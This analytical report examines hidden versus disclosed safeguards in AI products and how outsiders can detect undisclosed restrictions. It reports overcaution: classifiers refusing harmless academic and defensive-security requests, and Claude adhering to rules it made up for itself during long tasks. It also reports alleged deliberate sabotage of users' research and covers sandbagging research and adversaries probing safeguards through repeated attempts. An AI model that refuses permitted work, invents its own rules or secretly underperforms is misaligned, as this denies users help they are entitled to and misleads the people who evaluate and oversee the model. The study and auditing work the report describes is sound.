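### When a reason helps

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether giving reasons for refusals still helps when refusals become more frequent. They showed 599 people in the United States 18 questions with prepared answers, some correct and some false. The system refused zero, two or four of the questions, depending on the group. Some refusals came with a reason, either that the system had found too little relevant information or that the information it had found was conflicting.

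When the system refused only twice, giving a reason for refusing raised users' satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When it refused four times, satisfaction rose from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even when a reason helped, people were less satisfied with a refusal than with a false answer, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones.

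Giving reasons for refusals did not improve people's opinion of the system as a whole. Nahar and colleagues averaged 13 ratings, including trustworthiness, competence and intention to use the system again, and found no significant difference between any of the groups, so refusals did not significantly lower people's opinion either. People also did not rate the remaining answers of a system that sometimes refused as any more accurate than those of a system that never refused.

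These refusals were about missing knowledge. Users may find it easier to accept an admission like "I couldn't find enough information" than a company's judgment that their request is dangerous, which can sound like an accusation. The researchers also assigned the reasons, which did not describe anything that had happened inside a model but still raised satisfaction. A company could apparently get the same benefit from a false explanation, so users' satisfaction is not evidence that an explanation is true.

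Outside the laboratory, explanations are often too general to help. *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined the published policies of 14 generative AI tools and users' experiences of them. According to the University of Chicago's summary, the study drew on more than a thousand public Reddit posts about moderation. Users generally said that the tools blocked obviously malicious material well. But the tools also blocked fiction writers' use of violence in historical and fantasy stories, identical requests got different results, and the explanations gave little idea of what had gone wrong or how to fix it. Appeals, where they existed, could be very slow. One user had stopped using a tool because they were "afraid of triggering arbitrary warnings".

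Reddit posts overrepresent people with complaints, so they can't show how common these problems are. They do show a harm that the experiments don't measure. A person who can't work out the rule may avoid harmless requests that the rule clearly allows, and refusal rates leave out requests that people never make.

There may be no single wording for a restriction notice that suits everyone. In *Beyond Compliance*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied how 22 creative writers reacted to a chatbot that refused ordinary writing requests. Their reactions depended on the stage of the work, their beliefs about writing and the role they wanted the AI to play. In a preliminary study with eight other writers, one said that a refusal needed "a reasonable reason so that it's more acceptable". A small interview study can't show how many people agree with her, and a chatbot that won't help with a story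 outline is unusual. Still, a novelist and a security researcher could well want different things from a notice.

### Evidence from other systems

Research on other software and on human behavior helps explain the mixed results, though none of the following studies tested a chatbot's safety restrictions.

Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, studied an online course in which students graded each other's work and software adjusted the grades. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they received an explanation of how it worked. The benefit disappeared when he gave them more detail. Students whose grades met their expectations trusted the system about the same regardless of how much they were told.

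Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, analyzed 32 million Reddit posts. After moderators explained a removal, the odds that they would remove the user's later posts went down. Explanations from bots worked about as well as explanations from people. Moderators chose when to explain, so users who received explanations may already have differed from those who did not. Jhaver also led a survey of 907 Reddit users whose posts had been removed, 37% of whom did not understand why. Respondents who had received an explanation were more likely to think the removal fair.

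Social media companies also use a form of silent degradation, which users call shadowbanning. They show a person's posts to fewer people without telling her. In a survey for *Shedding Light on Shadowbanning* (Nicholas, 2022), nearly one in ten American social media users believed that a platform had done this to them in the past year. The figure measures suspicion, and some of those people had probably just written unpopular posts. But mistaken suspicion is part of the damage that silent degradation does, as Mowshowitz argued about Fable 5.

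*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) found across 13 experiments that people who disclosed their use of AI at work were trusted less than people who did not mention it. However, trust fell further when a third party exposed the use of AI. Whether disclosure preserves more trust than silence therefore depends heavily on how likely others are to find out.

### Why the results differ

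The studies disagree partly because their participants learned different things. Kizilcec's students and Nahar's participants already knew about the bad result, a low grade or an unanswered question, and learned from the explanation why it had happened. Schilke and Reimann's participants learned an unwelcome fact that they might never have suspected. A fallback notice provides both kinds of information, since it reveals that a weaker model wrote the answer and gives a reason. The notice should be a relief to a user who had already noticed a drop in quality, but it may be bad news to one who was happy with the answer.

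Disappointment also affects how users respond. In Kizilcec's study, explanations helped only students with disappointing grades. Zheng and colleagues found that the match between a response and people's expectations accounted for about 73% of the variation in satisfaction. That figure is probably inflated, because each participant rated both within moments, and someone who was generally pleased or annoyed would score them alike. Still, users ought to be less disappointed by a restriction they know about before they pay or start work than by one they discover halfway through, even if the notice is identical.

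It may also matter whether users can act on the information. A poster who gets an explanation for a removal on Reddit learns which rule to follow next time. The warning that OpenAI eventually added to Codex included a link that a security researcher could use to apply for trusted access. "I found conflicting information" gives a person nothing to act on, and by the fourth time it is another refusal. This explanation fits the evidence well, but it remains a plausible guess because none of these experiments changed only whether people could act on a notice.

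The studies also measured different things. Satisfaction, continued use, obedience to rules and trust can each change without the others. A company that wanted fewer repeat violations could reasonably give explanations, as Reddit's moderators did, even if every user who got one was still annoyed.

### Do visible filters damage the reputation of AI safety?

Restrictions might affect trust in AI safety as a cause, as well as trust in the company that imposes them. In 2022, a contributor to an online forum argued that the public regards visible filters as "safety theater", a show of protection that does little to prevent harm. He described companies that announce their commitment to safety, block a harmless request, and then answer the next one with something offensive or dangerous. He suspected that companies mainly wanted to avoid legal liability, and warned that if they called this "AI safety",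 people would come to dismiss the researchers who work on catastrophic risks from AI.

To support this, he argued that censors often look wrong in hindsight, citing Hollywood's Hays Code, which restricted what films could show. He also argued that filters can hide a model's faults without removing them, so a serious problem may go unfixed because nobody outside sees it.

One person replied in agreement and described the problem as political, arguing that many centrists and conservatives already distrusted technology companies as biased censors and would see AI safety as more biased censorship. The original author answered that people on the left were just as frustrated, for instance by blocks on sex education and queer topics. He thought people's objections varied too much to blame one party's politics.

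Another commenter was much more skeptical, arguing that models without filters were open to real abuse and citing a bot that Twitter users had tricked into making violent threats. The commenter also doubted that filters changed many minds, because people who liked image generators already knew about the dangers and thought the benefits were worth it. In the commenter's view, the dispute between researchers concerned with catastrophic risk and those concerned with bias predated filters and extended well beyond them. The commenter did not accept the handful of tweets in the original post as evidence of public opinion.

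The critic was right about the evidence. Nobody in the exchange had measured public opinion, and Nahar and colleagues later found no general penalty for a system that refuses, although the refusals they studied were not about safety. The argument is more persuasive about influential observers. Dean Ball's complaint that Anthropic's "secret sabotage" strengthened the case against AI safety closely matches the prediction in the 2022 post, except that he was objecting to a hidden safeguard.

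That difference exposes a problem with the post's advice. The post urged companies to admit when their real motive for a restriction was liability, which would help people judge it fairly. But it also preferred restrictions that users would not run into, such as leaving sexual material out of a model's training data instead of blocking words in a request. Such restrictions may well feel less oppressive, but they would protect the reputation of AI safety partly by being harder to notice. Anthropic found in June 2026 that this can go badly when people find out.

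### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to compare giving users weaker answers silently with telling them about the switch to a weaker model. A good one would randomly assign people to four groups and let them use a chatbot on tasks with checkable results, such as repairing faulty programs. The first group would get strong answers throughout. The second would get weaker answers on a fifth of the tasks, with no notice. The third would get the same weaker answers, with a notice naming the weaker model and the reason for the switch. The fourth would get strong answers throughout but see the notice on a fifth of the tasks, which would show whether the notice itself makes people discard good help.

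Besides asking people about trust, the researchers would also need to record which answers people used, which they checked, how long they took and whether their finished programs worked. They could then calculate $D$. If people in the silent group reported more trust but used more bad code, the secrecy would have created unjustified trust. If notices led people to throw away good answers and produce worse programs, that would be a serious argument against the notices.

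The experiment would then need a second stage, because silent degradation may reduce trust mostly when people find out about it. Half of each group would learn, from either the company or a news report, that the company sometimes weakens answers without saying so. Everyone would then rate the chatbot again. If trust also fell among people who had received only strong answers, Mowshowitz would be right that a hidden safeguard harms even people whose answers it never weakens.

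A laboratory study has already used part of this design. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), participants did three cybersecurity tasks with a chatbot that gave sound advice, then two with one that researchers had trained to give incorrect advice. At the end, participants were told about the switch, received the correct advice, and could withdraw their data without losing their pay. Because the chatbot with incorrect advice always came last, tiredness or growing familiarity could have affected how people treated it. The new experiment should spread the weaker answers randomly through the session.

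The study would not be very expensive. With about 175 people per group, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, which is smaller than the effects in the manipulation study. Splitting the groups for the second stage would require more people. A harder problem is that volunteers paid for half an hour have little invested in a chatbot, while the angriest users of Fable 5 and GPT-4o relied on one for their work or spent their evenings with it. An AI company could learn much more by running the study over several months with subscribers who consent.

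## What does hiding a safeguard gain, and what does it cost in accountability?

Hiding a safeguard can make it harder to defeat, because an adversary can't easily tell when an attempt has failed. It also stops everyone else from noticing the safeguard's mistakes. Companies could avoid much of this harm and retain some of the security benefit by telling users when a restriction applies but keeping the exact rules private.

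### The security argument

A notice that helps a wrongly restricted user also helps an adversary. Suppose a rival laboratory wants help that a company has decided not to give, and each attempt has a 1% chance of getting past the safeguard. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^n$$

If a rival has a 1% chance of getting past a safeguard on each attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts is about 87%. If every block comes with a notice, the rival knows immediately which answers are at full strength and can ignore the rest. To hold the rival's chance to 10% over the same 200 attempts, the company would have to cut the chance per attempt to about 0.05%. Real adversaries also learn from their failures, which makes notices even more useful to them. This supports Anthropic's argument, in the statement Willison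 reproduced, that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it.

If the company hides the safeguard, the rival still gets two full-strength answers on average, but they are mixed in with 198 weakened ones. Secrecy doesn't block any answers by itself, but it forces the rival to check them, so its value depends on how hard checking is. An engineer can run a short program to see whether it works, but advice about a training run that will last for months is much harder to check. In a field like that, a company can tolerate a few more misses, so it can aim the safeguard at fewer requests and release it sooner.

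The rival may learn to recognize weakened answers anyway. Its staff know the subject and can compare the answers with those of other models. Anthropic also disclosed in Fable 5's system card that it would weaken some answers.

The usual reply is that someone who has never seen the full-strength answer may not recognize a weakened one. Research on sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test, supports this. *Propensities Please* (2026) notes that sandbagging is hard to detect because it is measured against the model's real ability, which may be unknown. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a contest in which one team had to work out which models the organizers had trained to sandbag. The organizers required the honest models to score no more than five percentage points below the models they came from, because there was no reliable way to verify that a weaker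 model had lost an ability rather than withholding it.

However, the team in that contest also had a trusted model for comparison, and a rival using Fable 5 can use Opus 4.8 in roughly the same way. If Fable 5 were consistently worse than Opus 4.8 at designing training systems but better at nearly everything else, the rival would have good reason to be suspicious. Anthropic could avoid this by keeping the weakened answers about as good as those from Opus 4.8, but it would then withhold no more from the rival than an open fallback to Opus 4.8 does. The reply therefore works best when the weakening is mild and gives the least protection.

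It is also odd that Anthropic did not apply the same reasoning to cybersecurity and biology, where an adversary's success could kill many people. If secrecy makes safeguards stronger, these fields seem like the first places to use it. One possible explanation is that Anthropic could build on the classifiers it already used against chemical and biological weapons on its earlier models. Another is that hidden mistakes might be more dangerous in these fields, since a hospital engineer could install a security fix without knowing that it was deliberately poor. But Anthropic gave neither reason in its public explanation, and the second is an argument against silent degradation in any field where people act on the answers.

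The speed of the reversal also weakened the claim that secrecy was necessary for a quick release. In the revised system card, Anthropic wrote that it had prioritized the robustness and coverage of its classifiers so that it could launch sooner, and would improve their precision afterward. Evidently it could release a visible safeguard quickly if it was willing to flag more legitimate work. The main benefit of secrecy was therefore precision, which helped the researchers whom a broader safeguard would have flagged. Anthropic has not published figures on the size of that benefit.

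### Why a small share of traffic doesn't mean few mistakes

Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's estimate, from the original card, that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. This estimate doesn't show that the safeguard is precise, because a safeguard can affect a tiny share of traffic and still be wrong in most of the cases where it acts.

Suppose a company receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are prohibited. Its classifier catches 90 of these and wrongly flags 0.02% of the legitimate requests, or about 200.

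| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited requests | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Legitimate requests | 200 | 999,700 | 999,900 |
| All requests | 290 | 999,710 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier flags 290 requests, about 0.03% of traffic. Only 90 of them are prohibited, so 31% of its flags are correct.

This would be a very good classifier by most standards. It catches 90% of what it should and leaves 99.98% of legitimate requests alone. The trouble is that there are almost 10,000 legitimate requests for every prohibited one, so even a minute error rate produces more false flags than true ones. In general, if a share $p$ of requests is prohibited, the classifier catches a share $c$ of those, and it wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, then

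$$\text{share of flags that are correct} = \frac{pc}{pc + (1-p)f}$$

For 90% of the flags to be correct in this example, the company could have only ten false ones, so it would have to cut $f$ from 0.02% to 0.001%. If it kept the same classifier but received ten times as many prohibited requests, about 82% of the flags would be correct. Outsiders can't tell which situation they are looking at from the share of traffic alone.

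The numbers are hypothetical, and Anthropic's real safeguard may have been much more accurate. Even with these numbers, its statement that a hidden safeguard would have "very few false positives" could be true, because 200 in a million is very few. But the 69% chance that a flag is a mistake matters more to a researcher whose request the classifier has flagged.

A visible safeguard could easily have a worse error rate than a hidden one. If the company had to flag ten times as many legitimate requests to make it robust, there would be about 2,000 false flags, and only about 4% of all flags would be correct. The hidden safeguard would give 200 people a weaker answer without their knowledge, while the visible one would affect 2,000 people who know and can respond. Someone who cares only about the average quality of the answers should probably prefer the hidden safeguard. The argument against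 it is that those 200 people can't respond to a restriction they don't know about, and people who might have helped them can't do so.

### The costs of secrecy

Users who don't know about a safeguard can't report its mistakes. If even one in 20 of the 2,000 people who got notices complained, the company would have 100 examples to learn from. The 200 people who got no notice would at most report a bad answer, and the company would have to work out that its safeguard was the cause.

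Users could tell when Fable 5's visible safeguards were triggered, so outsiders were able to find many errors. An unnamed tester, writing on the site seconds0, gave the model 120 harmless academic multiple-choice questions, and its classifier blocked 43 of them, or 36%. The test was small, covered one configuration, and depended heavily on the choice of subjects, so it doesn't show how often ordinary users had the same problem. But anyone who doubts the result can repeat the test. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, could also see the problem, and called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" in a post that Goldman quotes.

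Secrecy also makes it easier to extend a restriction to new targets and purposes. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that companies can introduce or withdraw this kind of intervention quickly, and could in theory aim one at a demographic group, a political party or a single person. A model trained to be impartial might favor a certain government whenever a classifier detected a certain subject. Governments might also press a company to use the tools it had already built, as they have pressed social media companies to hide or promote certain kinds of speech. Forethought does not claim that any AI company has done this, only that outsiders would find it very hard to know.

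A gradual expansion of a hidden safeguard would be even harder to spot, because users often think that a model has become worse, and there are many possible causes. Goldman reports that earlier in 2026, developers complained that changes Anthropic had quietly introduced to Claude Code, its coding tool, made it perform worse. If Anthropic had widened a hidden safeguard at that time, the complaints might have sounded much the same.

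Published principles for a model's behavior offer less protection than they appear to. Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how it wants the model to behave, says Claude should help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short, and explicitly rules out deceptive sandbagging. Forethought thinks the hidden safeguard plausibly went against this commitment, even though Anthropic had not changed the principles it trained the model on. It therefore suggests that companies publish a "system spec" covering everything between the user's request and the answer. Employees would then have a clear standard to point to if they saw the company breaking it.

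For evaluators, the problem is that they can no longer tell what they have measured. Suppose a safeguard affects a share $r$ of the questions in a test. If the model scores $s$ on the unrestricted questions and $w$ on the restricted ones, its overall score is

$$(1-r)s + rw$$

An evaluator who sees every fallback can work out how much of the test the safeguard affected, the model's score on that part, and its score on the rest. If the safeguard is hidden, she sees only the overall score. A score of 76 might come from a model that scores 76 throughout, or from one that scores 80 on four-fifths of the test and 60 on the fifth where the safeguard weakened its answers.

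A model's score can change greatly depending on whether the fallback model's answers count. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, gives an example from Fable 5, whose fallbacks are visible. Vals AI, a company that tests models, scored it in two ways on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. With Opus 4.8 answering the questions that Fable 5 refused, the score was 93.18%, which ranked second. When Vals AI counted each refusal as a failure, the score was 55.56%, which ranked 94th. A customer can use the first score to estimate what she will get with the fallback turned on, and the second to see how much of the test Fable 5 could answer correctly by itself.

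Even visible fallbacks can take work to find. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event, so evaluators had to search the logs to learn which model had done a task. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, they found a pass rate of 22.8% when Fable 5 had worked alone and 17.6% when its safeguards had triggered a switch to Opus 4.8. Some of that gap may be because the tasks in the second group were harder.

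Users also can't contest a decision they don't know about. They can't ask for a review, look for a better tool or point out that their work is harmless. Some ask the model what happened, but that is a poor substitute for being told.

Hidden safeguards caused trouble for Anthropic again in late November 2026, when users accused it of training Claude to sabotage their work. *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work* (Levytam, 2026) reports the company's reply that it had removed the undisclosed safeguards from the original Fable 5 in June, and that the model's overcaution explained some of the new complaints. Soha's Vietnamese news report, *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude*, gives more detail. Pietro Schirano, a startup founder who had a contract with Anthropic, claimed that Claude tried to ruin AI research at every stage. He built a tool called DoNotSabotage to keep his work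 from reaching Claude.

Schirano's evidence was weak. When he confronted Claude, it admitted a mistake but did not explain it. Drew Breunig, founder of Cmpnd, pointed out that chatbots almost always apologize when challenged, even when they were right. Edwin Arbus, a spokesman for Anthropic, gave a more ordinary explanation, saying that Claude was sticking too rigidly to rules it had made up for itself during long tasks and that the company had seen the same thing in its own work.

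Arbus may well be right, but users could not easily check his denial, and he conceded that Anthropic had weakened answers for two days in June. He also confirmed that the company had limited the AI research abilities of a newer model, Fable 5.2, in training. He reasonably distinguished this from sabotage, since a less able model can still give the best answers it is capable of. But such a limit applies to every answer, so there is no particular moment to show a notice. Breunig thought Anthropic had lost the trust of people working at the frontier of AI, citing the limit on Fable 5.2 as one reason.

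A hidden safeguard may drive away some of the people a company would most like to help. Research on making AI safer often involves training models and studying their internal workings, which can be hard for a classifier to distinguish from frontier development. The day after Fable 5's release, a safety researcher wrote on an online forum that he had asked many friends in the field about the hidden safeguard. He said that almost none could tell whether it would affect their research, and that they were extremely hesitant to use the model. These were one person's friends on the first day, so the finding may not generalize. Their caution still made sense, because one deliberately weakened piece of code could make a good training method look useless in an experiment.

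### When the restricted users are competitors

A safeguard that restricts a company's competitors creates a further problem, because the company may gain from its own mistakes. If Anthropic wrongly blocks a biologist, it only annoys a customer, but if it wrongly blocks an engineer at a rival laboratory, it also slows down a rival. It therefore has less commercial reason to correct the second kind of error, and secrecy removes the complaints that might force it to.

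The timing in June made this harder to ignore. Goldman reports that Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public just over a week before it released Fable 5. There is no evidence that the share sale influenced the safeguard. But investors in an AI company care a great deal about its lead over its rivals, and Anthropic was asking those rivals to believe that the safeguard was about safety.

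In a post quoted by Fortune, Jeremy Howard proposed a way to remove the suspicion. The company with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everybody else would be free to. "By definition, this means the frontier doesn't advance," he wrote. But a rival could use the best model to build a better one, and the frontier would then advance under a company that might be less careful. Howard's proposal is still a good test of motives. If a company thinks that using its model for AI research is dangerous, it should at least explain why its own use is safe enough.

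Anthropic explained the restriction by saying that other developers might lack "commensurate safeguards". If that is the real concern, a developer that shows it has good safeguards should be able to get the restriction lifted. Anthropic planned this kind of trusted access for biology, but it did not mention a similar route for AI developers in its revised account of the safeguard on frontier development. Such a route would be awkward for Anthropic to run alone, since a company should not be the only judge of whether its competitors are responsible, but an outside body could vet them. If Anthropic still refused access to developers that passed, a commercial motive would become a much more convincing explanation.

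Outsiders have no good way to tell whether a safeguard serves safety or the company's self-interest when they can't see whom it affects. Secrecy is therefore hardest to justify in the area where Anthropic chose to use it, although none of this proves that the restriction was a pretext.

### Options between full disclosure and secrecy

A company can take partial measures between hiding a safeguard and publishing everything about it. The table compares four of them, each taken on its own.

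| Measure | What an adversary learns | What a wrongly restricted user can do | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the category but not the threshold | Which subjects the safeguard covers | Avoid the tool for those subjects | Which answers the company weakened, and how often it was wrong |
| Give an immediate notice with a coarse reason | That a particular attempt failed | Report the mistake or use another tool | What in the request triggered the safeguard |
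| Delay the notice | The same, but later | Recheck old work and report the mistake late | The restriction itself, until the notice arrives |
| Give the details only to an auditor | Very little | Nothing directly | Everything the auditor does not publish |

Keeping a classifier's threshold private is easy to defend, because few honest users need to know how suspicious a request must look before the classifier flags it. But publishing only the category leaves those users guessing about any particular answer, as it did with Fable 5.

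An immediate notice with a coarse reason, as in Anthropic's revised design, does much more. It gives an adversary the signal that the security argument warns about, but it doesn't reveal which words or files caused the flag, so adversaries and honest users both still have to guess.

A delayed notice is the most interesting compromise, although no AI company appears to have tried it for this purpose. A week after receiving a weakened answer, users could get a message that identifies it and offers to run the request again openly on the older model. The rival from the earlier example would eventually learn everything an immediate notice would have revealed, but each round of trial and error would take a week. A student could repair her thesis before handing it in. A programmer who had already put the faulty code into a hospital's computer system would be much worse off, so a delay is unsuitable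 wherever people act on answers quickly. Some users would also still feel deceived by the delay.

Disclosing the details only to an auditor protects the most information and could reveal what share of flags are correct, which traffic figures can't. In the hypothetical example, an auditor who checked a random sample of 100 of the 290 flags could estimate that share to within about ten percentage points. If the auditor published the estimate, everybody would know that most of the flags were mistakes, and no adversary would learn how to avoid being flagged. But an audit that shows a company is treating users badly on average may not help any particular user. In the example, the 200 people who received weakened answers would still be left with them.

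The measures work better together. For most restrictions, a company could publish the category, give an immediate notice with a coarse reason, keep the threshold private and let an auditor check the error rate. The case for temporary secrecy is strongest when a company faces a new and serious danger and has no robust safeguard against it yet. Even then, it could announce the arrangement prominently, set an end date and commit to telling the affected users afterward. If Anthropic had said in its launch announcement that it would hide the safeguard for 30 days and then notify everyone affected, it would still have angered researchers, but they would have known when they could check its claims.

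## Can outsiders detect a restriction that has not been disclosed?

Outsiders can count open refusals fairly well, and they can often detect a switch to a different model. They have much more trouble detecting a safeguard that weakens a few answers from the model the user selected, because they rarely have an unrestricted version of that model for comparison.

### Traces in the product

The easiest method is to read the technical data that a chatbot's web page receives along with the text it displays. Users identified ChatGPT's safety router this way in September 2025. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025) examined 48 exchanges the day after the first posts about the router appeared on X. In the rerouted exchanges, the field that names the answering model read "gpt-5-chat-safety", a model OpenAI had not documented, although the user had selected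 GPT-5's automatic mode. Two other fields recorded that an "autoswitcher" was enabled and had determined the outcome.

The model's name is good evidence of a switch. The other fields are weaker evidence, because GPT-5's automatic mode already chose between a faster model and a reasoning model for ordinary reasons.

Lex also argued that any emotional or personal language could trigger the router. The best support for this is a pair of messages. "Distil that last reply for me" stayed with the selected model, while "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me", which used the tester's name for the chatbot, went to the safety model. Both messages give the same instruction, but this is only one pair, and the router may also have reacted to what came before each message. All the test conversations came from one person, and a language model parsed the data. Lex also looked for common features among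 the messages that had triggered a switch, without establishing how often similar messages went through normally. The data show that OpenAI rerouted some cheerful messages, which is hard to reconcile with a system for "acute distress", but they don't establish what rule the router followed or how often it applied. Lex called the evidence "irrefutable", which is fair for the router's existence but too strong for the other claims.

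This method works only while the company leaves the traces in place. OpenAI could have renamed the field or stopped sending it. A log also can't reveal a safeguard like Fable 5's, which didn't switch models.

Some users ask the chatbot which model it is. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested how easily a company could falsify the answer. They gave three models a system prompt saying that they were Meta's LLaMA, and the models generally identified themselves that way. Without such a prompt, the models tested could give little more than a family name and a developer. They correctly answered questions about their size or numerical precision less than 5% of the time.

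### Tracking refusals

Refusals are visible in a model's answers, so researchers can track them by sending the same questions to many models and repeating them on later dates. SpeechMap, an open research project, does this with requests to write contentious speech and publishes all its data. Its results can vary widely under one product name. xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 98.2% when it reasoned before answering and 62.6% when it did not, where a higher score means fewer refusals.

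Repeated testing can also catch changes that nobody announced. In August 2025, for example, GPT-4.1 began refusing far more requests about Israel.

A model's score can change even when the model hasn't. SpeechMap uses another language model to judge the answers and has replaced that judge, which can change the scores. If the project has kept the old answers, it can rescore them with the new judge to separate the two effects. AIM Research's *Grok Snaps ChatGPT Hides and One Hacker Logged It All* lists other problems, including possible bias in the judges and random variation in the answers. When it was published, the project had spent $1,400 on requests. Companies were also withdrawing older models quickly, so nobody could test them again. Repeated testing also raises the risk of a false alarm. If a tester checks an unchanged model every month and accepts a 5% risk each time, the risk of at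 least one false alarm in a year is about 46%.

SpeechMap's top scores are now so high that its developer has asked whether the test is reaching its limit. Mistral 3 Large scored 98.1% and Grok 4 scored 98%. The test can't reveal much further loosening in models that score this high, but it would still reveal a new restriction, which matters more here.

Tracking shows that refusals have increased but not what triggered them. Matched requests better indicate the cause. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, asked models for material criticizing political authorities in different countries. Its *An Export We Don't Want* reports that the models refused 34% of requests about places that restrict such speech and 14% of requests about places that do not. General caution about political criticism can't easily explain that gap, because it should affect both groups.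 The Board does not claim that anyone created the gap deliberately. Its fuller report, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), adds that refusals took many forms, which could confuse users, and that people may not know how these differences affect them.

Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, looked for what triggers refusals in 2,390 real requests from a competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but 12.2% were refused outright. The rate was 43.8% for system hardening, which means closing off weaknesses before an attack, and zero for reading logs. Requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload" were 2.72 times as likely to be refused, even when the students explained that they were defenders. Some of this difference may come from the subject of the requests, because the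 students chose their own words and people asking about malware naturally use more attack vocabulary. Sending each request twice, with and without the suspicious words, would show how much the words themselves matter.

Newer benchmarks build in this kind of comparison. Scale Labs' *Fortress* pairs each of over 1,010 prompts designed to elicit dangerous help with a harmless one, and reports separate scores for risky answers and needless refusals. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, added a broader measure. Described in *Toward a safer future*, it combines four public tests with one of the company's own to assess how well a model refuses harmful requests while answering harmless ones. Both approaches stop a model from earning a good score by refusing everything. Scale Labs also keeps some prompts private because developers might otherwise train on them.

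A simple count of refusals misses answers that only look cooperative. The Future of Free Speech, a research group, reports that when its partners at Princeton asked for social media posts opposing a viewpoint, some models wrote posts supporting it 22% of the time. Somebody has to examine the content of the answers to find such cases.

### Testing which model is answering

Statistical tests can compare answers without anyone judging their quality. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) test whether two sets of answers could have come from the same source. One set comes from the service under suspicion and the other from a reference the tester trusts, such as a copy of the model running on the tester's own computer.

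Their test measures how similar the answers are within each set and between the sets:

$$d = E[k(x,x')] + E[k(y,y')] - 2E[k(x,y)]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are two answers from the reference, $y$ and $y'$ are two answers from the service, and $k$ is the number of positions at which two answers to the same prompt match. If both sets come from the same model, an answer from the service should resemble the reference answers about as much as they resemble each other, so $d$ should be near zero. To decide whether $d$ is too large, the tester can repeatedly shuffle all the answers into two new piles and recalculate $d$ each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a $d$ at least as large as the original, the tester rejects the claim that the models are the same.

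With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it caught a typical alteration about three times in four. The alterations included compressing the model's weights to save money (quantization) and adding a hidden statistical mark to its text. In a separate experiment, the test detected fine-tuning on computer code more than half the time, even though the prompts were passages from Wikipedia. This result is encouraging for the detection of hidden fine-tuning, but the alteration was active for every request. A safeguard that switches on only for questions about chip design would not change the answers to the Wikipedia prompts, so those prompts would not reveal it.

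Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 and flagged 11. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's services failed every test, and Together AI's passed every one. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, and the published code lets others repeat the work. A flag doesn't prove that a service cheated its customers or gave them worse answers. Different software can make the same model behave differently, and Cai and colleagues never got exactly matching outputs from commercial services and their own computers on 100 queries, even with random word choice turned off.

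Cai and colleagues also looked for ways to beat such tests. Text classifiers can tell different models apart about 98% of the time, but they did no better than guessing when one model was a compressed copy of the other. When a compressed model supplied 20% of the answers, the statistical test flagged the service about as often as it would flag one that used only the genuine model. A company could also recognize well-known test questions and send those to the genuine model, while using the substitute for everything else.

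More detailed data would help. Some services report log probabilities, which record the probability the model assigned to each piece of text it produced. These are very sensitive to changes in the weights, but the tester needs a reference copy of the model, and Anthropic did not provide log probabilities in March 2025. A secure area of the chip can also certify which software and weights are running. In a test by Cai and colleagues with 64 simultaneous requests, using one reduced total output by less than 3%. Outsiders can use this method only if the company installs it and lets people check the certificates.

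Newer studies mostly examine resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) combined the Gao test with a method that identifies models by their characteristic answers, and applied both to unofficial services that claim to sell access to well-known models. At one service, the outputs sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed measurably from the official ones. According to the study, passing the test does not certify a service, since the result covers only the questions asked. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) addresses the mixing problem by estimating what share of requests a reseller sends to a substitute, using 16 models from ten families.

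These tests treat the developer's official service as the standard, so they can show that a reseller's GPT-5 differs from OpenAI's. But if OpenAI itself weakened some of GPT-5's answers, the weakened answers would be part of that standard.

### How many tasks a test needs

A tester who cares about quality can measure it directly by giving the model tasks with checkable results. Suppose that a model normally solves 70% of a certain kind of programming task, and that the tester suspects a hidden safeguard has reduced this to 60%. She needs one group of results from the suspect service and another from an unrestricted reference. She accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The number of tasks in each group is

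$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ is 0.7, $p_2$ is 0.6 and $\bar p$ is their average, 0.65. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The answer is about 356 tasks in each group, or 712 altogether, which a small research team could manage. Using the same tasks for both groups would usually reduce the number.

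The calculation assumes that the safeguard affects every task. If it affects only a fraction of them, the average falls by much less, and the required number rises roughly with the inverse square of that fraction.

| Share of the tester's tasks that the safeguard affects | Overall success rate | Tasks needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 356 |
| 50% | 65% | about 1,400 |
| 20% | 68% | about 8,400 |
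| 3% | 69.7% | about 370,000 |
| 0.03% | 69.997% | about 3.7 billion |

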